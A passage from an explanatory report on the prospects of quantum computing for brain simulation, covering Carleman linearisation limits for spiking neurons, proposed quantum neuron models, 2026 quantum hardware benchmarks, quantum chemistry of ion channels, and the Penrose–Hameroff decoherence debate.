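where m_j is the mass, x_j its displacement, κ_jk the stiffness of the spring between masses j and k, and κ_jj that of a spring attaching mass j to a wall. The algorithm stores the velocities and the stretching of the springs in the amplitudes. With 2^n masses, its running time grows only as a power of n.

The exponential speedup requires each mass to be attached to only a few springs, and the computer must be able to calculate the masses, stiffnesses and starting state quickly. The result also has to be a summary, such as the kinetic energy of a group of masses, because reading out every position would remove the speedup. *Quantum Simulation of Coupled Harmonic Oscillators* (2026) describes a first implementation, which still prepared the starting amplitudes from classical data.

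Spiking neurons do not behave like these masses. A synapse carries signals one way, unlike a spring, which pulls equally on both ends. Neurons also lose energy through the leak, whereas the masses conserve it. A spring's force changes smoothly and has no equivalent of a firing threshold. The method might suit models of small rhythmic changes in the average activity of brain regions, but ordinary computers can handle those models easily because they have few variables.

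### Why spikes defeat Carleman linearisation

Some neuron models generate the start of a spike themselves, using a nonlinear equation. One of the simplest is

du/dt = −u/τ + u²/(τ u_c)

where u is the voltage above rest, τ the time constant and u_c a critical voltage. Below u_c, the leak pulls the voltage back to rest. Above it, the squared term takes over and the voltage shoots upwards.

Carleman linearisation turns such an equation into linear ones by treating u², u³ and higher powers as separate variables. If y_k stands for u^k, then

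dy_k/dt = −(k/τ) y_k + (k/(τ u_c)) y_(k+1)

Every equation is now linear, but each depends on the next, so the chain never ends. The programmer has to cut it off after some power K and rely on the missing terms being small.

Liu and colleagues proved that their quantum version works efficiently under certain conditions, most importantly that a number R is below 1. R measures the strength of the nonlinear terms and outside input relative to the damping. They also proved that no quantum algorithm can solve all such problems efficiently when R is √2 or more. Individual problems can be easier, and in one numerical test on a fluid equation, the linearisation remained accurate at larger values of R.

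For the single neuron above, with no outside input, R is the starting voltage divided by u_c. If R < 1, the neuron starts below its critical voltage and never fires. Input does not change this. Liu and colleagues showed that when R is below 1, the solution always stays smaller than it was at the start.

The limit is stricter for a large network because R depends on the combined size of all the variables. For N separate neurons at the same voltage, the combined size is √N times the size for one. With 86 billion neurons and a critical voltage 15 millivolts above rest, each neuron would have to start within about 0.05 microvolts of rest. *Further improving quantum algorithms for nonlinear differential equations* (2023) describes a similar mismatch for reaction–diffusion equations, where the quantum algorithm needs a stronger condition than the equation does.

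The number of variables also grows quickly. With terms up to the third power, 86 billion neurons produce about 6 × 10^32 variables. In principle, 109 qubits have enough amplitudes to represent them, but *Explicit Quantum Circuit for Simulating the Advection-Diffusion-Reaction Dynamics* (2024) warns that this growth soon makes the approach unworkable even on quantum computers.

The reset after a spike is a sudden jump, which no polynomial equation describes exactly. It also discards information, because neurons with slightly different voltages all end up at the same value. Quantum gates have to be reversible, so the program would need extra qubits to store the discarded information. A quantum computer could run an ordinary simulation this way, storing each voltage in its own 32 qubits, but it would need 2.8 trillion qubits for the voltages of a human brain and would gain no speedup.

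### Quantum neurons so far

Several groups have designed quantum versions of neurons, mostly for machine learning rather than brain simulation. *Quantized Single-Ion-Channel Hodgkin-Huxley Model for Quantum Neurons* (2018) models a neuron with one kind of ion channel, using a proposed quantum circuit element whose resistance depends on its past. *Quantized Three-Ion-Channel Neuron Model for Neural Action Potentials* (2019) extends the model to three kinds of channel. *An Artificial Spiking Quantum Neuron* (2019) describes a neuron with two input qubits and one output qubit, which its developers tested by simulation on an ordinary computer.

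*A Quantum Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Spiking Neuron and Network* (2024) represents a neuron more directly. An incoming spike rotates a qubit away from its lowest-energy state, and the qubit's natural loss of energy serves as the leak. The chance of measuring a 1 represents the voltage. This makes use of a flaw in quantum hardware, but it uses at least one qubit per neuron, so it loses the compression that makes 47 qubits look sufficient.

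The running time of the spiking network by Chen and colleagues grows only as a power of the logarithm of the data's size. They tested it on image classification, where the output is a single label, whereas a brain simulation would have to follow the activity of all its neurons over time.

The largest network among these proposals has 729 nodes, less than a hundredth of the number of neurons in the cortical microcircuit. *Pattern Formation in Quantum Hierarchical Cellular Neural Networks* (2026) reports simulating it on an ordinary computer.

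### Quantum hardware in late 2026

Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, measured the largest random program that four leading processors could run with acceptable accuracy. They excluded programs that were too narrow or too short to be hard for ordinary computers.

| Processor | Physical qubits | Largest program (operations) | Qubits used | Operations per second |
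|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 | 6 | 20 million |
| IBM ibm_boston | 156 | 204 | 6 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 56 | 1,320 | 12 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios-1 | 98 | 1,504 | 16 | 303 |
| Helios-1 with error correction | 98 | 40 | 4 logical | 4.9 |

Helios-1 ran much smaller programs with error correction than without it, and ran them more slowly. Proctor and colleagues had chosen a simple error-correcting code that did not use the machine's full potential. Still, useful problems in chemistry and code-breaking need programs of about 3 × 10^8 operations, some 100,000 times larger than any in the table. If program sizes keep growing as they have since 2018, quantum computers will run programs of that size between 2050 and 2070. Some developers plan to do so in the early 2030s, which would require growth four times as fast. Error correction could make that growth possible,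 since without it errors are likely to limit programs to around 10,000 operations.

Error rates are still falling. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reported in November that Helios had achieved a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, or one in 200,000.

In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that a 70-qubit experiment had met the criteria for quantum advantage, meaning it had done a calculation that was impractical for ordinary computers. Others soon calculated the probabilities of all its results on ordinary computers. The researchers then posted a harder, 64-qubit version, for which *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) reports a fidelity of at least 0.349. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) reproduced the task on eight graphics processors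 with a fidelity of at least 0.908, in 864 seconds compared with 870 on the quantum computer. The task was to draw random samples from a quantum circuit, and it was chosen for its difficulty rather than its usefulness.

IBM has the most detailed public plans. It intends to link several processors into a machine with at least 1,000 qubits by 2027 and to deliver Starling, a fault-tolerant computer, in 2029 (IBM, 2026). In a November announcement, IBM (2026) said the next version of its Nighthawk processor should run 10,000 operations accurately. In October the American defence research agency DARPA admitted IBM to the third stage of a programme that independently tests whether companies can build a fault-tolerant machine (IBM, 2026). Google plans a computer with a million physical qubits, but Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists no date for it.

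EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* gives Starling's planned capacity as 100 million operations. Starling would have about four times the 47 logical qubits needed to encode a human brain's synaptic weights, but could run only a millionth of the operations needed to load them.

### The chemistry of channels and receptors

Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising uses for quantum computers. Electrons in a molecule follow quantum mechanics, and the number of amplitudes an ordinary computer needs to describe them exactly can grow exponentially with the number of electrons. The input is small, mainly the types and positions of the atoms, and the answer may be a single energy, so chemistry avoids both the loading and the readout problem.

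For brain simulation, such calculations could improve estimates of how strongly an ion binds inside a channel, or a transmitter or drug to its receptor. Researchers could use the results in ordinary molecular simulations, which supply opening and binding rates for neuron models. The benefit would be greatest where ordinary approximations fail, as they can for molecules containing certain metals. Ordinary computers may be enough for many ions and receptors.

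Proctor and colleagues give the example of FeMoco, the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that some bacteria use to convert nitrogen from the air. Finding one of its energy levels would take 1,459 logical qubits and a billion of the most resource-intensive operations, well beyond Starling's planned capacity. Even faster energy calculations would not make it feasible to simulate the brain molecule by molecule, which the 2008 Roadmap estimated would take 10^43 operations per second. Quantum computers could help researchers determine what belongs in a neuron model, but an ordinary computer would still have to run the model.

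### Does the brain compute by quantum effects?

All these comparisons assume that neurons process information in ways that ordinary physics can describe. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff disagree. Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematical understanding cannot result from any computation. In the 1990s he and Hameroff proposed that the physical basis of this understanding is in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells. In their theory, the proteins enter joint superpositions that collapse through an effect of gravity, producing moments of consciousness about 40 times a second.

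The main physical objection is decoherence, the loss of a superposition through contact with its surroundings. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long superpositions could last in a warm, wet brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, and collisions with nearby ions and water molecules would end a superposition of firing and not firing in about 10^−20 seconds. For microtubules he obtained about 10^−13 seconds. A spike lasts about 10^−3 seconds, so either superposition would disappear long before it could affect the neuron's signalling.

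Hameroff replied in 2002 with Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński. They objected that Tegmark had analysed a different kind of superposition, with electric charges much further apart than in their theory. Using his formula with their own assumptions, they calculated that superpositions would last 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. This is up to a billion times longer than Tegmark's result, but still at least 250 times too short for events that happen 40 times a second. To close the gap, they suggested that ordered water and a surrounding protein gel might shield the microtubules. This is the weakest part of their reply, because nobody has shown that such shielding can preserve superpositions for long enough in a living neuron.

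*Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) warns that models that use quantum mathematics to describe human decisions are not evidence of microscopic quantum coherence in the brain. People sometimes mistake them for such evidence.

If Penrose and Hameroff are right, simulating a brain becomes much harder. Hameroff has estimated that the microtubules in one neuron perform about 10^16 operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, this comes to almost 10^27 per second, about 400 million times LineShine's speed. Superpositions shared by many proteins would require even more computation, because an ordinary computer might have to track exponentially many amplitudes. A large enough quantum computer could handle those more naturally. But it still could not simulate the brain if Penrose is also right that the collapse cannot be computed, because a quantum computer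 can only calculate what an ordinary computer could, given enough time and memory.
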